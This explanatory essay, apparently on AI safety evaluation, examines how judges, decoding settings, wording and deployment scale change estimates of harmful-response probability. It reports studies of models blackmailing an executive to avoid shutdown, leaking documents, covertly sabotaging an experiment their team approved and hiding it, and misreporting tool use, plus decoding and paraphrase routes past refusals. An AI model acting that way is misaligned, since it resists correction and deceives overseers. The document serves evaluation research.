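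The estimated probability of harm depends on the cut-off score for counting a response as harmful, even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, one response to a request about fake passports warned that making them is illegal, then offered general steps for educational purposes. The judge scored it 0.75, just enough to count as harmful. With a cut-off of 1, it would have counted as harmless, and the estimate for that request would have been lower.

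The StrongREJECT judge is also instructed to imagine being a malicious user and to grade harm by how much the response helps. A response with vague or incorrect instructions should therefore score low, while a useful one should score high even if it comes with a warning. This definition is sensible for requests about weapons or fraud, but it requires the judge to assess whether the instructions would work. The judge is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, and a model that small may be unable to reliably distinguish correct chemistry from chemistry that only sounds plausible.

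For their longer outputs, Zhao and colleagues replaced the word list with a cut-off on the score from a reward model, which is trained to rate how good responses are. Irrelevant or nonsensical text also got low scores, so they chose a very low cut-off by hand to exclude it. They acknowledge that this cut-off misses some bad outputs.

If researchers change their definition of harm after an experiment, some methods let them reuse the responses. Liu and colleagues show that their estimate is still right on average under a new definition, because the original model generated every token. Plain sampling has the same advantage. Importance sampling may fail because it draws responses from a version of the model prone to one kind of harm, which might rarely produce the kind that the new definition adds.

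*Estimating Tail Risks* raises the more serious worry that a sufficiently capable misaligned future model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't recognise. The measured probability would then be close to zero, and none of these methods would reveal the error.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. The probability of an answer $a$ then depends on every chain of reasoning $r$ that could have led to it:

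$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 99% of a model's reasoning chains for a dangerous request conclude that it should refuse, and a harmful answer follows these with probability 0.0001. The other 1% conclude that it should help, and a harmful answer follows those with probability 0.9. The harm probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.9%. An engineer who looked at the answer probabilities after one typical chain would get 0.01%, about 90 times too low.

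Plain sampling handles this automatically, because each draw includes a new chain of reasoning. *Estimating Tail Risks* describes how importance sampling could do the same. The tester would draw the reasoning and the answer together, weight them by their joint probability, and show the judge only the answer. The researchers haven't tried this because of the compute it would require, and the weights could become very unstable over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Bounded enumeration wouldn't work, because even if it kept 99% of the probability at each step, its guaranteed coverage after 1,000 tokens would be about 0.004%.

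### Closed models

The faster methods need access that most outsiders don't have. *Estimating Tail Risks* needed the weights to make the harm-prone version. Kapoor and colleagues needed next-token probabilities for every partial response in the tree. Liu and colleagues used the model's internal states to decide which partial responses to copy. Companies that sell access to closed models generally keep the weights and internal states private, and may show customers the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, or none.

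A company can apply these methods to its own models. The formulas don't depend on a model's size, but the experiments on harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks* and by Kapoor and colleagues used small open models, most of them from 2024. Harmful answers may be rarer in the largest current systems, and a harm-prone version of such a system might not produce every kind of harm that the original can.

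Outside testers have to use repeated sampling. They can set a useful upper limit on the probability of common harms, but to show with 95% confidence that the probability of harm for a single request is below one in a million, they would need about three million responses, none of them harmful.

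## How temperature and decoding rules change the harm probability

Three million harmless responses to a request would be evidence about the probability of a harmful response only under the decoding settings that the tester used. In the two-step example, the same weights and request give a harm probability of zero under some settings and almost 10% under another.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

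To apply a temperature $T$, the software divides every token's score by $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The second uses only the ordinary probabilities, raising each to the power $1/T$ and then rescaling them to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them and 2 takes their square roots before rescaling.

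In the two-step example, "Sorry" is 49 times as likely as "Sure" at temperature 1 (0.98 against 0.02). At temperature 0.5 it is 49², or 2,401, times as likely, and at temperature 2 it is √49, or 7, times as likely. The more likely of two tokens stays more likely at every temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the limit is greedy decoding. As the temperature rises without limit, every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely.

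Two other common rules remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Sure" falls to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.9604), or 0.000416. The probability of a harmful continuation after "Sure" rises from 0.6 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692, and after "Sorry" it falls to about one in a million. The harm probability is therefore

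$$0.000416 \times 0.692 + 0.999584 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.00029$$

At temperature 2, "Sure" has a probability of 1/8. Harmful continuations have a probability of 0.551 after "Sure" and 0.0307 after "Sorry", which gives

$$0.125 \times 0.551 + 0.875 \times 0.0307 \approx 0.096$$

The probability of a harmful response is 0.013 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature makes harmful responses about 45 times rarer, and doubling it makes them about seven times as common. At temperature 2, 28% of the harmful responses begin with "Sorry", up from 8%.

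The harm probability is zero under greedy decoding, as before, and also with top-p 0.95 at temperature 1. "Sorry" alone has more than 0.95 of the probability, so the software drops "Sure". At the next step, it drops the harmful continuation for the same reason.

Settings can also interact. If the software applies the temperature first and then a top-p of 0.95, the harm probability stays at zero up to a temperature of about 1.32. Just above that, the probability of "Sorry" falls below 0.95, so the software can sample "Sure" again, and the harm probability jumps to about 2.9%, or one response in 35. If the software applied top-p first, the harm probability would stay at zero at any temperature.

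### When a lower temperature makes harm likelier

Suppose another request is less obviously dangerous, and the model begins its response with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.4. As before, the probability of a harmful continuation is 0.6 after "Sure" and 0.001 after "Sorry". At temperature 1, the harm probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 0.36. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Sure" and the probability of a harmful continuation after it both rise to 0.692, so the harm probability is 0.692 × 0.692, or about 0.48. Greedy decoding gives the harmful response every time.

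| Setting | Harm probability if "Sure" has 0.02 | Harm probability if "Sure" has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.00029 | 0.48 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.013 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, whether or not they are safe. An operator who does this as a precaution will get fewer harmful responses to requests that the model nearly always refuses, but more to requests that it usually answers.

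The example has only four possible responses, two of them harmful, so its harm probability approaches one half as the temperature rises. But a real model has a large vocabulary, and very high temperatures make its tokens almost equally likely, so it produces harmless gibberish. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with a top-p of 0.9 and no other restriction. Its detector flagged 70.5% of the model's responses as degenerate text at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2. A model's harm probability for a request it usually refuses may therefore rise with temperature and then fall.

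### Cooling tokens and cooling whole responses

The software applies the temperature to one token at a time. One could instead raise the probability of each complete response to the power $1/T$ and rescale once at the end. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures give different distributions. In the two-step example at temperature 0.5, the second procedure squares the probabilities of the four responses, and the harmful ones get a share of

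$$\frac{0.012^2 + 0.00098^2}{0.012^2 + 0.008^2 + 0.00098^2 + 0.97902^2} \approx 0.00015$$

That is about half the 0.00029 from ordinary cooling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out why. Under ordinary cooling, the probability of a response $y$ is

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L}$$

where $Z_t$ is the number the software divides by to make the probabilities sum to 1 at step $t$. These numbers depend on the text so far. In the example, $Z_2$ is 0.52 after "Sure" but 0.998 after "Sorry", and dividing by 0.52 nearly doubles the probability of every response that begins with "Sure". The other procedure divides every response by the same number.

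According to *Reasoning with Sampling*, ordinary cooling generally favours tokens with several unlikely completions, while cooling whole responses favours tokens with a few likely ones. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the ordinary method "myopic" because it is based only on the next token. The two methods can move a harm probability in opposite directions. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.55 and leads to ten equally likely harmful texts, while "Sorry" has a probability of 0.45 and always leads to the same refusal. At temperature 0.5, ordinary cooling raises the harm probability from 55% to 60%, but cooling whole responses lowers it to 13%. Greedy decoding would begin with "Sure" and produce a harmful text with a probability of 0.055 at temperature 1, although the refusal is about eight times as likely.

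A response's total probability under one setting is therefore not enough to calculate its probability under another. The harmful "Sure" response has a total probability of 0.012 at temperature 1 (0.02 × 0.6). Another response could have the same total if its first token had a probability of 0.012 and the rest were certain. At temperature 0.5, the "Sure" response has a probability of 0.00029, while the other response has a probability of 0.00015 if a single alternative first token had the remaining 0.988 at temperature 1.

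An engineer who has saved the full next-token distribution at every step can use importance weights to estimate the harm probability at temperature 0.5 from responses drawn at temperature 1. The same method can't estimate the harm probability under unrestricted sampling from the logs of a system that runs with top-p at 0.95, because those logs never contain the responses that top-p excludes.

### Greedy decoding against 10,000 draws

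By 2023, researchers had found that changing the decoding settings alone made some open models answer harmful requests they otherwise refused. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compares one greedy response to each of its 313 harmful requests with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 draws |
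|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful greedy response to just one of the 313 requests, but sampling produced harmful responses to more than 50.

The right-hand column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 draws, which is different from the harm probability. If a request has a harm probability of $H$, the chance of at least one harmful response in $n$ draws is $1 - (1 - H)^n$. With $H$ at one in 10,000, that chance is 63% after 10,000 draws. A request that gets one harmful response counts the same as a request that gets 5,000. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore compatible with an overall rate as low as 0.0074%, the rate if each of those requests had produced exactly one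 harmful response.

The left-hand column, by contrast, is an average harm probability. Under greedy decoding, each request's harm probability is 0 or 1 (rounding errors aside), so the share of requests that get a harmful response equals the average harm probability. The table therefore doesn't show whether a single draw at temperature 1 is more likely to be harmful than a greedy response.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With few draws at temperature 1, Llama gives harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen does, but after 1,000 draws per request the order reverses. (The paper's text calls the Llama model "Llama-3.2-8B" here, apparently by mistake.) This can happen because requests with a small harm probability rarely produce harm in a single draw, but many of them do over a thousand draws. Suppose one model has a harm probability of 0.5 on two of a hundred requests,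 and another has a harm probability of 0.001 on fifty of them. With one draw per request, the first model's expected harm rate is 1% and the second's is 0.05%. After 1,000 draws, the first model has given a harmful response to 2% of requests and the second to about 32%. The reversal is a good reason not to rank models on a few draws, but it isn't evidence that decoding rules change the ranking, because the temperature was fixed.

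Greedy tests may also hide differences between situations. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a model can seem equally safe under greedy decoding whether or not the prompt mentions a safety team's audit, yet behave quite differently in the two cases under sampling, because the difference is often larger among its less likely responses.

### What happens to a single draw

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used 100 malicious requests and a range of decoding settings to estimate both the harm rate for single draws and the rate for the best of many attempts. The average single-draw rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-many rate climbed with repeated sampling. Harm probabilities also varied much more between requests as the temperature rose.

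The two-step example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 on 98 requests and 0.6 on another two. Under greedy decoding, the average harm probability is 2.0%, because those two requests always get a harmful response. At temperature 1 it is also 2.0%, because those two have become safer and the other 98 slightly riskier. At temperature 0.5 it drops to 1.0%. But a user who makes ten attempts at each request will get at least one harmful response to 2% of the requests under greedy decoding and to 14% at temperature 1.

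*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar for harmful requests sent directly, without a jailbreak. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harm rate for one draw was 0.16 under greedy decoding and 0.12 at temperatures 0.7 and 1. Over 1,000 draws, the rate of getting at least one harmful response was 0.61 at temperature 0.7 and 0.71 at temperature 1. The higher temperature therefore helps someone who can retry, even though a single sampled response is, if anything, slightly safer than a greedy one.

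Other studies found that harm rises with temperature even without retries, though by varying amounts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) took 100 responses per prompt from one model at each temperature. The failure rate, which counted both failures to refuse and explicitly harmful text, was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made attacks succeed more often against most models, but some models were far more sensitive than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models based on Llama always had a worse average harm score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the change had no discernible effect on models based on Mistral.

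*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also varied top-p and top-k. Attacks generally succeeded more often when either setting let the model sample from more tokens, but temperature had the largest effect. On a benchmark of difficult attacks, the success rate rose sharply for both models tested once the temperature exceeded 0.8.

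Larsen got the opposite result. Across his four models, full compliance with harmful requests was rarest at temperature 1 (3.0%). He suggests that the higher-temperature outputs may have been less coherent. Another possible explanation is that some of the requests resembled the example in which "Sure" has a probability of 0.6, so lowering the temperature made compliance more common. Some responses may also have moved into the partial compliance category.

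Whether a higher temperature raises or lowers the harm probability should therefore depend on the requests as well as the model. High temperatures will tend to look dangerous on a test set of requests that the model almost always refuses, but they can look harmless or even helpful on one with many borderline requests.

Models also come with different default settings, so comparing them at their defaults measures the combined effect of model and settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) lists developer-suggested temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 for three open models. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50 as the most commonly used configuration. With those settings, the harm probability in the original two-step example is zero, so a report that gives only "temperature 1" omits the settings that matter most in that example.

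### Whether decoding changes the propensity or only its expression

Someone who attributes the propensity to the weights can say that temperature changes how the propensity is expressed but not the propensity itself, much as a volume control changes how a recording sounds but not what is on it. Howard and colleagues similarly treat refusal as a policy that developers train into the model, and want to stop high temperatures from overriding it. Their software first generates a greedy response. If the response continues to match a known refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise the software discards it and samples at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models.

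In the same study, a simple classifier could use the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any text, to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Given a random prompt that led to a refusal and a random prompt that didn't, the classifier gave the first a higher refusal score more than 99% of the time for every model. So the weights and prompt largely determine whether the most likely response is a refusal before any decoding rule is applied.

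The greedy response doesn't necessarily show the model's real propensity. In the example where "Sure" has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding gives a harmful response every time, although the model refuses 40% of the time at temperature 1. Nothing in the weights marks the greedy response as the true one, and pretraining fits the probabilities at temperature 1.

The raw distribution is a better candidate for what decoding expresses. It is the same under every setting and determines the harm probability at each of them. But the harm probability at temperature 1 doesn't determine the harm probability at other settings. Suppose a model gives one harmless response a probability of 0.98702 and spreads the rest over 1,298 first tokens, each of which has a probability of 0.00001 and is certain to lead to harm. Its harm probability at temperature 1 is 1.3%, the same as in the original two-step example.

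| Setting | Two-step example | Harm spread over 1,298 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.029% | 0.000013% |
| Temperature 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 50 | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Temperature 2 | 9.6% | 81% |

The two cases start with equal harm probabilities, but changing the temperature makes them unequal. The 1.3% therefore can't be a fixed propensity that decoding merely turns up or down. Decoding changes the chance of harm without changing the raw distribution. This is consistent with the literal view, which defines that chance for a stated decoding rule.

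The deployed-system view also predicts that changing the set-up can matter as much as changing the model. Howard and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. The table shows the share of these prompts for which at least one response was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2 with their method |
|---|---|---|---|
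| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |

Raising Llama's temperature from 1 to 2 increases its figure almost as much as switching to the worst model at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the new decoding rule lowers Gemma-4-E4B's figure by more than the gap between the best and worst models. The figures cover ten attempts and include some harmless prompts that the model should have answered, so they are not harm probabilities. The models also had different top-p and top-k settings. Even so, the changes are large enough that a figure for "the model" means little without its decoding settings.

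The ranking of the models supports the deployed-system view less. Most models keep roughly the same place when the temperature rises from 1 to 2, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order), although the safest model changes from Llama to Gemma-4-12B and Qwen2.5-7B moves from worst to third worst. This stability is some evidence for a tendency that belongs to the model, but it covers only seven models and one kind of change to the set-up.

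## How wording, system prompts and scale of use change the harm probability

Temperature and top-p adjust a distribution that the context has already determined. Changing the context can shift the harm probability much more, even when the new text means the same thing to a human reader.

### Twenty-five wordings of one request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used the language model Grok-3 to paraphrase the harmful requests it had already tested. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests about biological hazards and wrote 25 paraphrases of each of the other 309. The paraphrases still ask for harmful things, but they contain none of the tricks that people use to get round a model's safety training. The paper estimates the harm probability of each paraphrase by importance sampling. It gives figures for two randomly chosen requests, one about demeaning somebody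 because of their gender and one about spreading hostility to foreigners.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Foreigners | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.19 |
| Foreigners | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.28 |
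| Foreigners | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from about one harmful response in eight million to more than one in four on the request about foreigners.

A change in wording can cause a jump of that size because token scores go through an exponential. If a new wording raises the score of "Sure" by 2 relative to "Sorry", the odds of "Sure" rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the two-step example, that raises the harm probability from 1.3% to 8%. Changes at successive tokens also multiply. If each of five tokens in a row became 18 times as likely, the whole text would become nearly two million times as likely, which is about the increase seen in Llama.

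The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. As a check, 100 ordinary responses were drawn for each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, but the exact ratios in the table are doubtful, especially where the starting figure is too small to check.

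Some of the effect may come from changes in meaning, since a model may answer a milder request more readily. The researchers found the paraphrases generally equivalent to the originals, but a few of the published samples are milder. One drops a plan to beat up a neighbour and asks only about a physical confrontation, and another no longer mentions tricking a shop.

Even so, somebody who picked one of the 25 paraphrases of the request about foreigners at random would get a harmful response from Llama at least 1.1% of the time (0.28 ÷ 25), even if the other 24 never produced one. A tester who measured only the original wording would have reported a figure about 86,000 times lower. People who ask how likely a model is to help with "this request" usually mean the request in any wording. The answer is then an average over wordings, and one or two of them can account for nearly all of it.

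### System prompts and simulated blackmail

The operator's system prompt is part of the context too. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he is having an affair. In the main version, the system prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicts with the company's new direction. A second version removes the goal, and the model reads in the emails that its replacement will have the same priorities. In another scenario, nobody threatens the model, but a rival company that claims to share its goal asks it for confidential documents. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model.

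| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflicting goal | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking documents, with conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

These figures are historical, since all the models date from 2025 or earlier, but they show how much a rate can depend on the surrounding text. Removing the goal barely changed Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate but almost eliminated blackmail by GPT-4.1. The models also ranked differently across scenarios. Qwen3-235B was much less likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail the executive but much more likely to leak documents. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflicting goal.

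Small additions to the system prompt had large effects. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In the leaking scenario, Anthropic tried eight goals, and the model's leaking rate ranged from 2% for a goal about putting ethical principles first to 84% for one about individual autonomy.

Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, and had removed the harmless ways for the models to achieve their goals, so none of these rates estimates how often models misbehave in real offices. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had done anything similar.

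Anthropic also tried instructing the model to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs. It stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those runs. This is only an association, because whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have led it to blackmail. Its stated reasoning also may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

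The effect of the notice itself is easier to interpret. It was a few lines long and forbade nothing, but it cut the blackmail rate by more than half. Without it, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version. With the notice, the two groups contain about 80 cases of blackmail, and the overall rate would be only 30% even if every run in which the model took no position had also ended in blackmail.

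Independent researchers have since extended Anthropic's test to 22 models from nine developers. They varied the system prompt in five ways, ran each condition 100 times at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to classify about 7,000 responses. In an earlier round with seven models, a permissive system prompt raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B, a small model, from 18% to 68%. With 100 runs per condition, chance can't explain a 50-point gap. But the prompt explicitly allowed all strategies, including the use of personal information about stakeholders. That comes close to suggesting blackmail, so part of the increase may come from the model following instructions.

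The same change of prompt affected models differently. An instruction to protect human safety cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate from 95% to 10%, but DeepSeek V3.2's only from 94% to 73%. Five more recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at 0% or 1% in every condition tested. This is the best evidence so far for a tendency that belongs to the model, because these models had the lowest rates under every system prompt.

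Finding no blackmail in 100 runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with a true rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The study also tested only a fraction of the possible combinations of its 22 models, three scenarios and five prompts, which would need 33,000 responses at 100 each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models, wrote that the scenario was a test, so its rate of zero may apply only to situations it recognises as tests.

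Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, and they looked for new failures instead. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment, but its team decides to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 covertly interfered in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did.

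Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenario by trial and error, mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has found the version that would trigger the behavior. Twenty runs also give a rough estimate of the true rate. Eleven covert cases in 20 are compatible with a rate of about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate of up to about 16%.

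Their results also complicate what Anthropic found about Claude Opus 4. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The sample is tiny, but there is no sign in it that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better. A tester therefore can't correct for test recognition by scaling up every model's rate by a fixed amount.

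### A million queries

A company that runs a chatbot needs to know the average probability of a harmful response across all the prompts its users send. Multiplying that average by the number of prompts gives the expected number of harmful responses.

Suppose users send a million queries, each with a harm probability of one in a million. The expected number of harmful responses is 1, but there may be none. The formula for repeated draws from one request also applies here, and gives the chance of at least one as 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more than one. (A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks* mistakenly gives the chance of at least one as approximately 1, which is the expected number.) With ten million queries, the expected number is 10, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000.

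Real prompts don't all have the same harm probability. If $H_i$ is the harm probability of prompt $i$, and the software draws one response to each of $n$ prompts with fresh seeds, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - H_i)$$

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and it depends both on the average harm probability and on how it is distributed across prompts. If 999,999 prompts have a harm probability of zero and one has a harm probability of 1, the average is still one in a million and the expected number of harmful responses is still 1, but a harmful response is now certain.

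Uneven distributions also make the average hard to measure. Suppose that out of a million prompts, 1,000 have a harm probability of one in a thousand and the rest have one in a billion. The average is again about one in a million, and the 1,000 risky prompts account for 99.9% of it. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A tester who drew a sample without any risky prompts would report an average a thousand times too low, even if they measured every harm probability in it perfectly.

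### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to weight the average is to use real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company randomly samples recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Another model then labels the response for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of responses that get a label is the forecast for the new model's rate after release.

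OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a forecasting method that used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases, its forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the rates after release on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and many rates barely change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall as the replay method. The replay method gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave the better forecast for 8.

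The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that the users' messages came from the right population. Large errors remained, so most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the live product. If the replay software had matched the live product perfectly, using the previous model's conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

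The average harm rate across ordinary users is fairly stable, although the harm probability of a single request can change by a factor of a million with its wording. Replacing one month's ChatGPT users with another's changed the rates only moderately. Forecasts from WildChat, a dataset of public conversations from a different source, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. But small differences in the surrounding software could change a rate by a factor of 20, so any propensity the average measures belongs to the model in a particular product. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who use the model through other software, and conversations with attached files.

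Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as an evaluation 5.4% of the time and replayed traffic 5.1% of the time, but it classified conventional tests that way almost every time. This is a considerable advantage, given how much a mere mention of testing changed Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate.

The method can't measure harms rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

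*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rarer events by using an artificial population of prompts. A program turns random numbers into strings of words, and the model always answers with greedy decoding, so all the randomness is in the prompts. The program finds the prompts with the worst responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as bad, and repeats the process. If it keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and 30% of the final group passes the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0003.

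They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, not harmful ones, but their definition also applies to harm. They describe the probability as a property of the model together with the distribution of prompts, and found that it varied substantially with both. They also say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

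### Forecasting the worst prompt

When a few prompts account for most of the harm, a developer needs to know how likely the worst prompt is to cause harm, and a small test set probably won't contain that prompt. Jones and colleagues forecast its harm probability using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

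They first convert each prompt's probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score, and the two logarithms spread out the very small probabilities. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the share $S$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line near the top of the range:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed is where $S = 1/n$, which gives

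$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose that in a test, one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10<sup>−6</sup> and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−4</sup>. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
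|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who saw nothing above 0.01% in testing would therefore expect a prompt with a 6.5% chance of harm among a million.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. Measuring the true harm probability of every request would have taken too many samples, so in most experiments they instead used the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing harmful instructions. They could calculate this exactly from the token probabilities, without generating any text.

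Using the probability of one harmful sentence as a stand-in for the harm probability gives a lower bound, because that sentence is only one of many harmful responses. The stand-in may also rank requests differently from the harm probability, since a request could make that exact sentence unlikely and a more detailed set of instructions likely.

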